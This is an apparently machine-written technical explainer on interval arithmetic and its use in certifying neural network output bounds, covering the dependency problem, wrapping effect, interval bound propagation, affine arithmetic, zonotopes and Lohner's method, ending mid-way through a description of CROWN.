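# What interval arithmetic teaches about proving two-sided bounds on neural networks

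## What is a two-sided certificate, and what does interval arithmetic guarantee?

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Someone who knows only that a length is between 2 and 3 metres uses the interval [2, 3] in the calculation. The result is another interval, which provably contains the true answer. Mathematicians developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s to control rounding and measurement errors in scientific computing. More recently, researchers have used it to bound a neural network's output when its input varies within known limits.

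A *two-sided certificate* is a pair of proved bounds on an answer, one from each direction. The usual alternative is a *point estimate*, a single computed value with no proved error bound. When the answer is a set of possible outputs, interval arithmetic alone bounds it from only one direction, even though its results always have two endpoints.

### Interval operations and the inclusion theorem

The interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b. The sum of two intervals is the set of all sums of one number from each, and the same idea defines differences and products. Each of these sets is again an interval, with endpoints that follow from those of the operands:

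- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

Subtraction pairs opposite ends, because the smallest difference comes from the smallest first number and the largest second one. Multiplication needs all four products of the ends, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order. For example, [−2, 1] × [3, 4] = [−8, 4]. For an increasing function such as the exponential, applying the function to both ends is enough.

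When each variable in a formula f ranges over its own interval, the resulting set of inputs is an *input box*, and the exact set of values that f takes on it is the *range*. By the inclusion theorem, replacing every operation in the formula with its interval version produces an interval that contains the whole range. A set proved to contain the whole range is an *outer approximation*.

The proof starts with any point x in the input box, so each variable's value lies in that variable's interval. By definition, if two values lie in their intervals, their sum, difference or product lies in the sum, difference or product of those intervals. Applying this to each operation in turn shows that f(x) lies in the final interval. Rump (2010) emphasises in a review of the field that this argument doesn't require knowing where f has its maxima or how steep it is.

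Van Emden and Moa (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*, distinguish a formula from the function it computes and point out that many formulas can compute the same function. All of these formulas give correct outer approximations, but some approximations are much wider than others.

### The dependency problem

For x in [0, 1], x − x is always 0, but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The rule treats the two occurrences of x as independent, so it computes the range of x − y with x and y varying separately. This *dependency problem* is a leading cause of *overestimation*, the amount by which an outer approximation is wider than the true range. Rump notes that exact operations on arbitrary sets would give the same result if applied one after the other. Those operations also don't use the fact that both operands are the same number.

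Rewriting the formula sometimes reduces overestimation. On [2, 3] the function x² − x has the range [2, 6], while interval evaluation gives [4, 9] − [2, 3] = [1, 7]. The equivalent formula (x − ½)² − ¼ contains x only once, and its interval evaluation gives exactly [2, 6]. By a general theorem, interval evaluation has no overestimation, rounding aside, when each variable occurs at most once. Rump knows of no general recipe for rearranging a formula to minimise overestimation.

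An early overestimate can become very large when later operations amplify it. One of Rump's examples applies the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially, to an expression in x. On [0, 4] that expression never exceeds 2.68, but its interval bound is 32 because x occurs in it more than once. As a result, the interval evaluation of the whole function has an upper end of about 39 trillion, although the true range is roughly [−0.30, 6.72].

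A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so the exact endpoint of an interval often falls between two of them. Outward rounding moves the lower endpoint down and the upper endpoint up to numbers the computer can represent, so the computed interval still contains the exact result.

### Networks, input boxes and the margin

A feedforward neural network is a long formula, so the inclusion theorem applies to it. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b, giving z = Wx + b. It then applies an activation function to every entry of z. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards. A common activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Another is tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 and 1. The last layer usually has no activation.

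ReLU and tanh are both non-decreasing, so we can compute their interval versions by evaluating them at the two endpoints. Passing an input box through the network this way, one layer at a time, is called *interval bound propagation* (IBP). IBP also has the dependency problem. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x) and the output is their difference. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] IBP returns [−1, 1]. A trained network is unlikely to contain such an obvious case, but the neurons in a layer share their inputs, so the values the next layer combines are rarely independent.

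For an image classifier, the input box typically contains every image you can get by making each pixel of a given picture brighter or darker by at most some small amount ε. For a network that steers a vehicle, the box might contain all positions and speeds compatible with the sensor readings. Some researchers use other shapes. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024), for example, starts from a ball around a centre point and allows a choice of distance measures. The ball is a box when distance means the largest change in any one coordinate.

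A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the score of the true class minus the score of a rival. If the margin against every rival stays positive over the whole input box, no permitted change to the image alters the answer, and the classifier is robust there. If it is negative anywhere in the box, some permitted change causes a mistake. The sign of the smallest margin in the box therefore decides robustness. (Conventions vary: in *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) the worst-case margin has the opposite sign, and a negative value means robust.)

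Bounding the two scores separately can give a looser bound on the margin than bounding the margin directly. Suppose the true class's score lies in [3, 6] and the rival's in [2, 5]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−2, 4], which doesn't establish robustness, even if the two scores rise and fall together and the true class always leads by exactly 1. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simple way to avoid this loss of precision. It replaces the last layer's weights with the difference between the true class's weights and the rival's, so that the network outputs the margin itself and the verifier bounds that single output.

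### Two meanings of "two-sided"

In its simplest sense, a two-sided certificate is a proved lower and upper bound on one number, such as the smallest margin over an input box. An outer approximation gives a lower bound. An upper bound is easy to get, because the margin at any input in the box is at least as large as the smallest one. The distance between the two bounds is the *gap*. The same idea works for statistics about a network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* bounds a classifier's true robust accuracy, the share of inputs on which it is both correct and robust, from below and above.

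A search that stops in the wrong place can give a weak upper bound on a minimum. Rump ran a standard minimisation routine on an oscillating function whose true minimum was about −0.296. The routine returned −0.042, and tightening its tolerances did not change the answer. That value is wrong as a point estimate of the minimum, but it is still a correct, though weak, upper bound if the function evaluation is rigorous.

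"Two-sided" can also describe a set. An *inner approximation* is a set proved to lie inside the range, so that the function really reaches every value in it. Goubault and Putot, in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*, express the contrast with quantifiers. A set Z is an outer approximation if for every input x in the box there is a z in Z with f(x) = z. It is an inner approximation if for every z in Z there is an input x in the box with f(x) = z. For x² − x on [2, 3] they use bounds on the slope to prove that

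[2.25, 5.25] ⊆ range ⊆ [1.25, 6.25].

The exact range, [2, 6], indeed lies between the two.

An ordinary interval enclosure has two endpoints, but it proves only the outer side of this kind of two-sided certificate. The enclosure [1.25, 6.25] shows that the function takes no value below 1.25, but not that it takes any value near 1.25. It gives only a lower bound on the minimum and an upper bound on the maximum. The inner approximation adds an upper bound on the minimum and a lower bound on the maximum, so the minimum must lie between 1.25 and 2.25 and the maximum between 5.25 and 6.25, with a gap of 1 in each case.

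The endpoints of an interval around a single fixed number, such as [3.14, 3.15] around π, do bound the same quantity from both sides. Rump warns that a wide interval around a range does not show that the problem is sensitive to its inputs, because the width may be entirely overestimation.

When there are several outputs, the outer box can also include combinations that no input produces, even if the interval for each output is exact. For example, a single layer without activation computes 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges, [1, 5] for the first output and [4, 9] for the second. The resulting box contains the pair (4, 8), but only the input (3.2, 2.4) produces that pair, and it lies outside the input box. The true set of output pairs is a tilted rectangle, so an upright box around it has to include corners that the layer never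 reaches. When this happens at every step, the excess compounds, which is known as the *wrapping effect*. Inner intervals for the separate outputs cannot be combined into an inner box in this way because, as Goubault and Putot explain, one input may reach a value of the first output and another input a value of the second without any single input reaching both.

### Proved, refuted or undecided

Many questions about networks concern a safety property, which requires the output to stay inside a permitted set for every input in the box. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how outer and inner approximations of the range help decide whether such a property holds. If an outer approximation lies inside the permitted set, so does the range, and the property holds. If an inner approximation contains a value outside the permitted set, the network produces that value for some input in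 the box, and the property fails. If the outer approximation extends beyond the permitted set but the inner one does not, the question stays open.

The bounds on x² − x over [2, 3] give examples of each outcome:

| Property | Outer approximation [1.25, 6.25] | Inner approximation [2.25, 5.25] | Verdict | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output ≤ 6.5 | satisfies it | satisfies it | proved | holds |
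| output ≤ 5 | violates it | violates it | refuted | fails |
| output ≤ 6.1 | violates it | satisfies it | undecided | holds |
| output ≤ 5.5 | violates it | satisfies it | undecided | fails |

The bounds alone don't distinguish the last two rows, although one property is true and the other false. A verifier that reported a violation whenever the outer approximation crossed the limit would be right for the limit of 5.5 and wrong for 6.1. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls this error a false alarm.

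Refutation does not require a large inner approximation. A single *witness*, a concrete input that violates the property, is enough: x = 3 gives 6 and disposes of the limit 5.5. Adversarial attacks on classifiers are searches for such inputs. What, then, does a whole inner set add? Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, compute both inner and outer approximations for ReLU networks, and use the inner ones to find an entire set of reachable predictions where an attack finds one. For Goubault and Putot, an inner approximation is also useful when it refutes nothing, because it limits how loose the outer one can be. In the example above, the outer interval has width 5 and the inner one width 3, so the overestimation is at most 2. (It is in fact 1.)

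However, an inner approximation cannot prove a safety property unless it covers the whole range. If repeated runs of Liang and colleagues' method find no violation, it gives a confidence level that the property holds, rather than a proof. That level is based on the share of sampled outputs that the method's inner sets cover.

Computing the exact range would remove the undecided cases, but it takes too long. For a ReLU network, the range is a union of many flat-sided pieces, and Kopetzki and Günnemann note that proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete. In practice, this means the known exact methods can take time exponential in the network's size. Better approximations still fail in borderline cases. The property "output ≤ 6" is true in the example, but an outer approximation whose upper end exceeds 6 by any amount fails to prove it. Rump states the general principle that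 methods of this kind solve problems whose answer stays the same when the data change slightly. This excludes a classifier whose smallest margin is exactly zero.

### From Moore's book to the Lorenz attractor

Several people defined interval operations independently. Rump traces the definitions back to 1931 and credits Sunaga with the first real applications. Sunaga's 1956 master's thesis at the University of Tokyo contained the inclusion theorem and outward rounding, but it was handwritten in Japanese and received little attention. The method became popular through the work of Ramon Moore, an American mathematician who had the idea in 1958 while at the aerospace company Lockheed. He made it the subject of his doctorate at Stanford and published the first systematic book, *Interval Analysis*, in 1966.

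In *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), an obituary by Moore's colleagues, George Corliss describes a summer spent removing more than 100 programming errors, each of which had produced an interval such as [1, 2] × 10⁻¹⁶ where the right answer was 0. In ordinary arithmetic he would have taken such a result for a correct zero with rounding error, but the interval excluded 0 and so proved the result wrong. Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall that Moore was also open about the failures of interval arithmetic, including the surprisingly wide bounds it gave for systems of linear equations. Luc Jaulin credits him with an early two-sided method for sets, published in 1992, which enclosed an unknown set of parameters between an inner and an outer collection of boxes.

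*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) contains one of the best-known proofs that rely on interval bounds. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three differential equations as a crude model of the atmosphere. Simulations suggested that almost all their solutions settle onto an intricate "strange attractor", on which solutions that start close together soon separate. For decades nobody could prove this, and the mathematician Stephen Smale included the question in his list of problems for the twenty-first century.

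Tucker covered part of a plane with small rectangles and had a program follow each one along the flow until it returned to the plane. At each step, the program used interval arithmetic with outward rounding to enclose the rectangle's image in a new rectangle, and it split any rectangle that had grown too large. All the returning rectangles landed inside the region where they had started. Because these rectangles enclose the true solutions, the solutions must also return to that region. Close to the origin, the flow becomes too slow for the program to follow, so Tucker used estimates derived by hand there. Similar bounds on how fast neighbouring solutions separate completed the proof.

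The guarantee still depended on the program being correct, and Tucker found and fixed some bugs in it. In *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Immler (2018) later certified the computations with a solver he had proved correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

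## Why do interval bounds grow from layer to layer?

Interval bound propagation puts a new box around the output of every layer, and the wrapping effect can add to the overestimation each time. If the previous box contains points that no input produces, the new box has to cover their images too. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005), a study of guaranteed bounds for differential equations, reports that Ramon Moore first observed the wrapping effect in 1965.

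### A rotating square

Rotating the square of points with both coordinates in [−1, 1] by 45 degrees moves each point (x, y) to ((x + y)/√2, (y − x)/√2). The square stays the same size, but its corners now lie on the axes, √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around it is [−√2, √2] in both coordinates, which is √2 times as wide as the original square and has twice its area.

Interval arithmetic keeps only the box. The next rotation turns the whole box, including its empty corners, so the new box must be wider by another factor of √2. After eight rotations, the true square has made a full turn back to where it began, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide.

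Smaller steps make the problem worse. A rotation by an angle α between 0 and 90 degrees widens the box by a factor of cos α + sin α. A full turn therefore widens it by a factor of about 480 in steps of one degree, but only 16 in steps of 45 degrees. Steps of 90 degrees cause no growth, because each rotation maps the square onto itself. This is a problem when solving differential equations through time, because shorter steps normally make the solution more accurate.

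### Repeated multiplication by a matrix

A similar calculation works for any matrix A. If the input box has half-width rⱼ in coordinate j, then each term aᵢⱼxⱼ can shift by at most |aᵢⱼ|rⱼ from its centre. Coordinate i of the output is the sum of these terms. It is furthest from its centre when they all shift as far as they can in the same direction, so its half-width is |aᵢ₁|r₁ + … + |aᵢₙ|rₙ. In matrix form, the new half-widths are |A|r, where |A| is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value.

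For a single step, this is the tightest possible box. After t steps with a new box each time, the half-widths are |A|ᵗr, while the tightest box around the true set has half-widths |Aᵗ|r. Re-boxing takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel.

In the long run, the powers of a matrix grow at a rate given by its *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The true set therefore grows at a rate given by the spectral radius of A, but the boxes grow at a rate given by the spectral radius of |A|, which is never smaller and can be much larger. For the rotation by 45 degrees, these spectral radii are 1 and √2.

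*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) proves that this growth is unavoidable once there is some error in every coordinate. A nonnegative matrix has a nonnegative eigenvector u whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius q. If the half-widths are at least δu for some small δ > 0, then after t more steps they are at least qᵗδu. Rounding errors are enough to produce such a δ, so exact starting data don't prevent the growth. With repeated 45-degree rotations, a half-width of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1 in about 106 steps.

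Neumaier also gives an example in which the two growth rates differ more sharply. The matrix has rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7), and its eigenvalues are 2 and ½. Distances between points roughly double per step in the long run, and after t steps they have grown by a factor of at most 17 · 2ᵗ. But the absolute values in each row add up to 10, so interval arithmetic makes a square box ten times wider at every step.

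The table compares the two examples, which both start from a box of half-width 1. The "true" columns give the larger half-width of the tightest box around the exact set.

| Steps | 45° rotation, true | 45° rotation, re-boxed | Neumaier's matrix, true | Neumaier's matrix, re-boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 26 | 100 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 111.5 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 1,792 | 100,000,000 |

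Neumaier's matrix approximates the motion near an unstable equilibrium of a differential equation. He shows that solutions starting within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the equilibrium stay within 0.002 of it for 35 steps. A box of half-width 10⁻¹⁵ that widens tenfold per step has half-width 1 after 15 steps, which makes it useless as a bound on solutions that are still within 0.002 of the equilibrium.

### Wrapping, cancellation and dependence

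Neumaier distinguishes three sources of overestimation:

- **Wrapping** comes from depth. It arises in long chains of nested operations that all depend on a small number of variables, and it also magnifies the bounds on rounding errors.
- **Cancellation** arises when a sum or difference is much smaller than its terms. The terms cancel, but the widths of their intervals add up. For example, 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²) is always 0, but for x in [−0.1, 0.1] interval evaluation gives about [−0.20, 0.22].
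- **Dependence** is the dependency problem in general, which also affects short formulas with little cancellation, such as x² − x on [2, 3].

In this scheme, wrapping and cancellation are both special forms of dependence. Neher and colleagues instead attribute the excess in the rotation example to the shape of the box. For a single rotation this is right, because each variable occurs only once in each new coordinate and both intervals are exact. But if two rotations are written as one formula, the first coordinate is ((x + y) + (y − x))/2, which equals y because x cancels. Interval evaluation treats the two occurrences of x as independent and gives [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1]. Over several steps, then, wrapping is the dependency problem spread across intermediate results.

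Neumaier's definition of wrapping is also slightly wider than the traditional one, which covers only systems that update the same number of coordinates at every step. The layers of a neural network often differ in size, so only the wider definition covers networks in general.

### What a random layer does to a box

In a layer without an activation function, the biases move the box but don't widen it, so the half-widths change from r to |W|r, just as before. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the two boxes for a chain of such layers. With three layers and input half-widths r, they are:

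- tightest box: |W₃W₂W₁|r
- IBP: |W₃||W₂||W₁|r

Each entry of the product W₃W₂W₁ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output. In the true network, paths with opposite signs partly cancel. IBP misses this cancellation because it adds up the paths' absolute values. For two layers, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP gives the tightest box for every input box exactly when all nonzero paths between any given input and output have the same sign.

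If a network's weights are non-negative and its activation functions are non-decreasing, it reaches its lowest and highest outputs at two opposite corners of the input box, and evaluating it there gives exact bounds. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build networks from parts with this property. Ordinary networks generally lack it because their weights have both signs.

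How much does IBP lose when the signs are random? Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, answer this for random orthogonal layers. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so it acts as a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The derivation has four steps:

1. Start with a box of half-width 1 in all n coordinates. The half-width of an output coordinate is then the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of the matrix.
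2. Each row of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. In a random orthogonal matrix, it points in a random direction.
3. The squares of the n entries add up to 1, so a typical entry has a size of around 1/√n. More precisely, for large n each entry nearly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, and its average absolute value is √(2/π)/√n.
4. Adding n such values gives an average of about √(2n/π). The spread around this average stays bounded as n grows, so in a wide layer the half-width of almost every output is close to it in relative terms.

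Computing a new box after every layer gives a half-width of about (√(2n/π))ᵏ after k layers. The product of random orthogonal matrices is itself a random orthogonal matrix, so the tightest box around the true output set has a half-width of about √(2n/π) for any number of layers.

For n = 100 the factor is about 7.98. After five layers, IBP gives a half-width near 32,300, roughly 4,000 times the true figure of about 8. The first layer really does widen the range by a factor of about 8. The excess comes from the other four layers, because IBP puts a new box around a tilted cube at each one.

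The result assumes square, random orthogonal layers with no activation functions. Krukowski and colleagues chose this case because orthogonal matrices are a natural starting point for training deep networks. Randomness matters as much as orthogonality, because some orthogonal matrices don't make the box grow. Each row of the identity matrix, for example, contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so its absolute values add up to 1. The same is true of any matrix that only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs. The sum reaches its maximum, √n, when all n entries of a row have the same size, 1/√n. Every orthogonal layer therefore widens a cube by a factor between 1 and √n in each direction, and a random one widens it by a factor of about 0.8√n.

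### ReLU, width, depth and input radius

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated how fast interval bounds widen in untrained networks, with ReLU included. Krukowski and colleagues still later described the wrapping effect as previously unexplored for neural networks.

ReLU halves the expected width of an interval when the weights are random and symmetric around zero. An interval [l, u] is then as likely as its mirror image [−u, −l], and the widths that remain after applying ReLU to both always add up to u − l, so on average half the width remains. If a neuron has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute value of w, each layer multiplies the expected width by nw/2.

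Shi and colleagues also measured this factor in an untrained seven-layer convolutional network. With orthogonal weights, it was 9.58 for layers whose neurons have 576 inputs and 13.54 for those with 1,152. Both values are almost exactly half of √(2n/π), as the two results together predict. ReLU slows the growth, but the boxes still widen roughly tenfold per layer.

A box can be wide without being loose, since the true set may have grown too. Mao and colleagues therefore measure *tightness*, the width of the tightest box divided by the width of the IBP box. A tightness of 1 means that the IBP box is the tightest possible, and a tightness of 0.01 means that it is 100 times too wide. In a network without activations, rescaling all the weights doesn't change tightness, because both widths change by the same factor. Shi and colleagues propose smaller initial weights that keep the IBP widths constant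 from layer to layer, which helps training but doesn't remove the looseness.

For two layers with random, normally distributed weights and no activations, tightness is proportional to one over the square root of the number of hidden neurons. With 500 hidden neurons it is about 0.056, so the IBP box is about 18 times too wide. ReLU improves the tightness by a factor of about √2 in wide networks, so the box is still about 13 times too wide. The improvement may come from ReLU switching off about half of the hidden neurons, which leaves fewer paths whose signs can cancel.

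Depth loosens interval bounds more than network width does. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of these random linear networks falls at least exponentially with the number of layers. In a six-layer network with at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer, the expected width of the IBP box is more than 5,600 times that of the tightest box. They measured the same pattern in untrained ReLU networks, where tightness fell polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth.

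In a network without activations, the input radius (the half-width of the input box) has no effect on tightness, because the widths of the interval box and of the smallest box containing the true outputs are both proportional to it. With ReLU, the radius can matter because in a larger input box some neurons switch between passing their input on unchanged and returning 0. In a very small box, each neuron normally stays in one of these two states, so the network is linear there.

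Loose intermediate bounds can also make a neuron seem to switch between inactive and active when it does not. Suppose the true input to a neuron always lies in [−1.5, −0.5], so its output is always 0. If the IBP interval has grown to [−3, 1], the interval after ReLU is [0, 1], and the next layer receives an interval of width 1 instead of 0. Fingerhut and colleagues note that the errors of layer-by-layer methods accumulate with depth and with the size of the input set.

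At the radii researchers usually study, switching may matter little. Mao and colleagues report that typically only about 1 per cent of neurons switch. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they compared the tightness calculated for vanishingly small boxes with the exact tightness. The two differed on average by at most 0.5 per cent at radii up to 0.05, the radius used in training, and by 2.2 per cent at 0.1.

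### Growth in trained networks

Trained weights are neither random nor orthogonal, so the formulas above don't predict how loose the bounds of a trained network will be. Mao and colleagues measured this for a four-layer network that classifies small colour images. They trained it on images that an attack had altered to cause mistakes, without using interval bounds. Its tightness was 0.001 when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of the full brightness range, and 0.007 for changes of up to 8/255. IBP boxes were thus about 1,000 and 140 times too wide, even for very small input boxes. (Training on the interval bounds themselves raised the tightness to 0.80 and 0.98, at a cost in accuracy.)

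Even modest overestimation can leave robustness undecided. In a small two-input network that Mao and colleagues use as an example, the rival class's score is always at least 0.3 below the correct class's, but IBP only proves that it is at most 0.6 above.

A more recent measurement shows how loose interval bounds can spoil a more precise method. CROWN is a linear relaxation method that bounds the output directly in terms of the network's inputs, but it first needs bounds on the hidden neurons. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split this calculation across two graphics processors and used IBP for some of the hidden neurons to limit communication between them. They tested the approach on digit classifiers from an annual verification competition, with an input radius of 0.02, and compared the output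 bounds with those of ordinary CROWN:

| Network | Largest loosening of lower bounds | Largest loosening of upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 256 × 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 256 × 6 | 792 | 750 |

In these names, the first number is the width of the hidden layers and the second indicates the depth. All the bounds remained correct, but the loosening was 140 to 190 times as large in the third network as in the second. The deeper networks also used IBP in more places, so this increase doesn't measure growth per layer alone. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain the increase by the spectral radius of |W|. Strictly, that argument applies to repeated multiplication by a single matrix. When every layer has its own weights, the product of all the matrices |W| determines the growth.

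Other recent work deals with the same knock-on effect. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) considers optimisation problems that contain a trained network, where loose interval bounds on the hidden neurons weaken the simplified problem that a solver uses to find its own bounds. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) attributes IBP's looseness to the relations between neurons that the boxes leave out. Its method describes some of these relations and solves linear programs for each neuron to tighten the bounds before using them to bound the next layer.

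## How much does tracking linear dependence help?

An interval shows how far a neuron's value can move, but not which inputs move it. *Affine arithmetic* keeps track of the inputs as well. It writes every quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of *noise variables*, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]:

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ

Quantities that depend on the same input share a noise variable, so that variable's contributions can cancel when a later layer combines the quantities. This makes the bounds exact for layers without an activation function. ReLU and other activations still cause overestimation, but in published tests the overestimation is usually far smaller than with IBP.

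### Shared noise variables

An input in [l, u] becomes the affine form (l + u)/2 + ε(u − l)/2, with its own noise variable ε. Adding two forms adds their centres and the coefficients of each noise variable, and multiplying a form by a constant multiplies its centre and every coefficient. The range of a form is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its noise coefficients.

Krukowski and colleagues give an example with x, y and z in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum of 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z by [−2, 4] + [−3, 5] = [−5, 9]. In affine arithmetic, x and y cancel, which leaves 2 + z and the exact range [1, 3].

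For a whole layer, the centres form a vector c and the coefficients form a matrix G, with a row for each neuron and a column for each noise variable. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns c into Wc + b and G into WG. These updates are exact, so the bounds are still the tightest possible after several layers without activations, and the rotating square from the previous section returns exactly to where it started after a full turn.

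Together, the neurons of a layer can take the values c + Gε, which form a *zonotope*, a flat-sided shape symmetric about its centre. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, which are the columns of G. A box is the special case where every neuron has its own noise variable. Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* that the minimum of a linear function over a zonotope has a simple formula, so a verifier can bound a margin directly.

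### The choice of slope for a ReLU

If a neuron's input z is never negative, ReLU leaves its affine form unchanged, and if z is never positive, the output is 0. Otherwise the neuron is *unstable*, and affine arithmetic approximates ReLU(z) by a straight line and adds a new noise variable for the error.

Take z = 1 + 2t with t in [−1, 1], so that z lies in [−1, 3].

1. The usual slope is u/(u − l), here 3/4. This is the slope of the line through the two ends of the graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3).
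2. The difference ReLU(z) − 0.75z is 0.75 at z = −1, 0 at z = 0 and 0.75 at z = 3. It is linear in between, so it always lies in [0, 0.75], or 0.375 ± 0.375.
3. With a new noise variable s for this error, the output becomes 0.75(1 + 2t) + 0.375 + 0.375s = 1.125 + 1.5t + 0.375s.

The total radius, or half-width, is 1.5 + 0.375 = 1.875, and the range is [−0.75, 3]. The true range is [0, 3], with radius 1.5, so affine arithmetic does worse than IBP for this single neuron.

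Krukowski and colleagues use a smaller slope. Their formulas in effect square the usual one, which gives 0.5625 here. The error radius rises to 0.656, but the total radius falls to 1.78. In general, a slope λ between 0 and u/(u − l) gives an error radius of (1 − λ)u/2 and a total radius of (u + λ|l|)/2. Lowering the slope narrows the range but turns more of it into new noise that cannot cancel with anything earlier in the network.

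This matters in the next layer. Suppose that layer computes ReLU(z) − z. It can do this because a second neuron passes on z + 2, which is never negative. The true range of ReLU(z) − z is [0, 1].

| Slope | Affine form of ReLU(z) | Radius for ReLU(z) | Bounds on ReLU(z) − z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 + 1.5s | 1.5 | [−3, 4] |
| 0.5625 | 1.219 + 1.125t + 0.656s | 1.78 | [−1.31, 1.75] |
| 0.75 | 1.125 + 1.5t + 0.375s | 1.875 | [−0.75, 1] |

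Slope 0 gives the same bounds as interval arithmetic, which are exact for the neuron but very loose one layer later. Slope 0.75 gives the widest range for the neuron and the narrowest one layer later. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains this geometrically. The line and its error form a parallelogram around the graph of ReLU. The parallelogram gets thinner as the slope rises to u/(u − l), where it is thinnest.

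No slope is best for every later layer. Krukowski and colleagues chose theirs by experiment, because it kept overestimation reasonably small and was fast to compute. A verifier can also keep a box alongside the zonotope. Jordan and colleagues show that if the box cuts off part of the zonotope, the verifier can use it to construct a strictly smaller zonotope for the ReLU outputs.

Smooth functions follow the same pattern. For softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, Krukowski and colleagues take the linear approximation at the centre of the set and bound its error with second derivatives. (Taylor models extend this idea to polynomials of higher degree.)

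### Lohner's moving coordinates and doubletons

Every unstable neuron adds a noise variable, so affine forms get longer as the calculation proceeds. Solvers for differential equations use an older method that keeps its description of the possible values the same size. Krukowski and colleagues trace it to Rudolf Lohner, who observed in 1992 that a solver can carry a coordinate system along with the solution instead of returning to the original axes after each step.

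The solver stores a set as x + Qq, where q ranges over a box and the columns of Q are the axes of that box. A linear step with matrix L changes the axes to LQ and leaves the box as it was, so there is no wrapping. However, each step also produces a new error box Δ with upright axes. The solver has to choose new axes Q̃ and enclose the old set and the new error together:

q̃ = (Q̃⁻¹LQ)q + Q̃⁻¹Δ

It must multiply the bracketed matrices together before applying them to the box, because applying them one at a time would bring back the wrapping effect.

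The simplest choice, Q̃ = LQ, keeps the old set exact. But after many steps the axes can become almost parallel, and even a small upright error then has very large coordinates along them. *QR factorisation* avoids this by writing LQ as Q̃R, where Q̃ has perpendicular axes and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Converting an error box to perpendicular axes widens it by a factor of at most √n in n dimensions, and the solver converts each new error only once. Another variant sorts the columns of LQ before factorising, taking the box widths into account.

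It also helps that R is triangular. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so replacing every entry by its absolute value doesn't change the spectral radius. For example, Neumaier's matrix from the previous section has rows (2, −10.1) and (0, ½) when one axis lies along the direction that doubles and the other is perpendicular to it. Repeated QR steps turn the axes towards this position, so in the long run the boxes only double at each step, as the true set does.

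A *doubleton* separates the input set from the errors. It has the form x + Cr + Qq, where Cr is the linear image of the original input box and Qq collects the errors in moving coordinates. At each step, the solver re-encloses only the errors. Krukowski and colleagues adapted doubletons to ReLU and to layers of different sizes. Lohner's method works so well for differential equations partly because a short time step changes the set very little, which isn't generally true of a network layer.

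Affine arithmetic keeps every error as a separate noise variable, while a doubleton merges them into one box per layer. A doubleton's description therefore doesn't grow with depth, but updating it requires multiplying dense matrices. The computation required is proportional to n³, where n is the size of the largest hidden layer.

### Zonotope verifiers and backward linear bounds

DeepZ, a network verifier that Gagandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2018, passes a zonotope through the network layer by layer. This is affine arithmetic with the usual slope u/(u − l) for unstable ReLUs.

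CROWN and DeepPoly use *linear relaxation* instead, which replaces the network with a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe the two methods' representations as mathematically equivalent. Both work backwards from the output. To find a lower bound on a margin, CROWN proceeds as follows:

1. Find an interval for the input of every hidden neuron, starting with the first layer.
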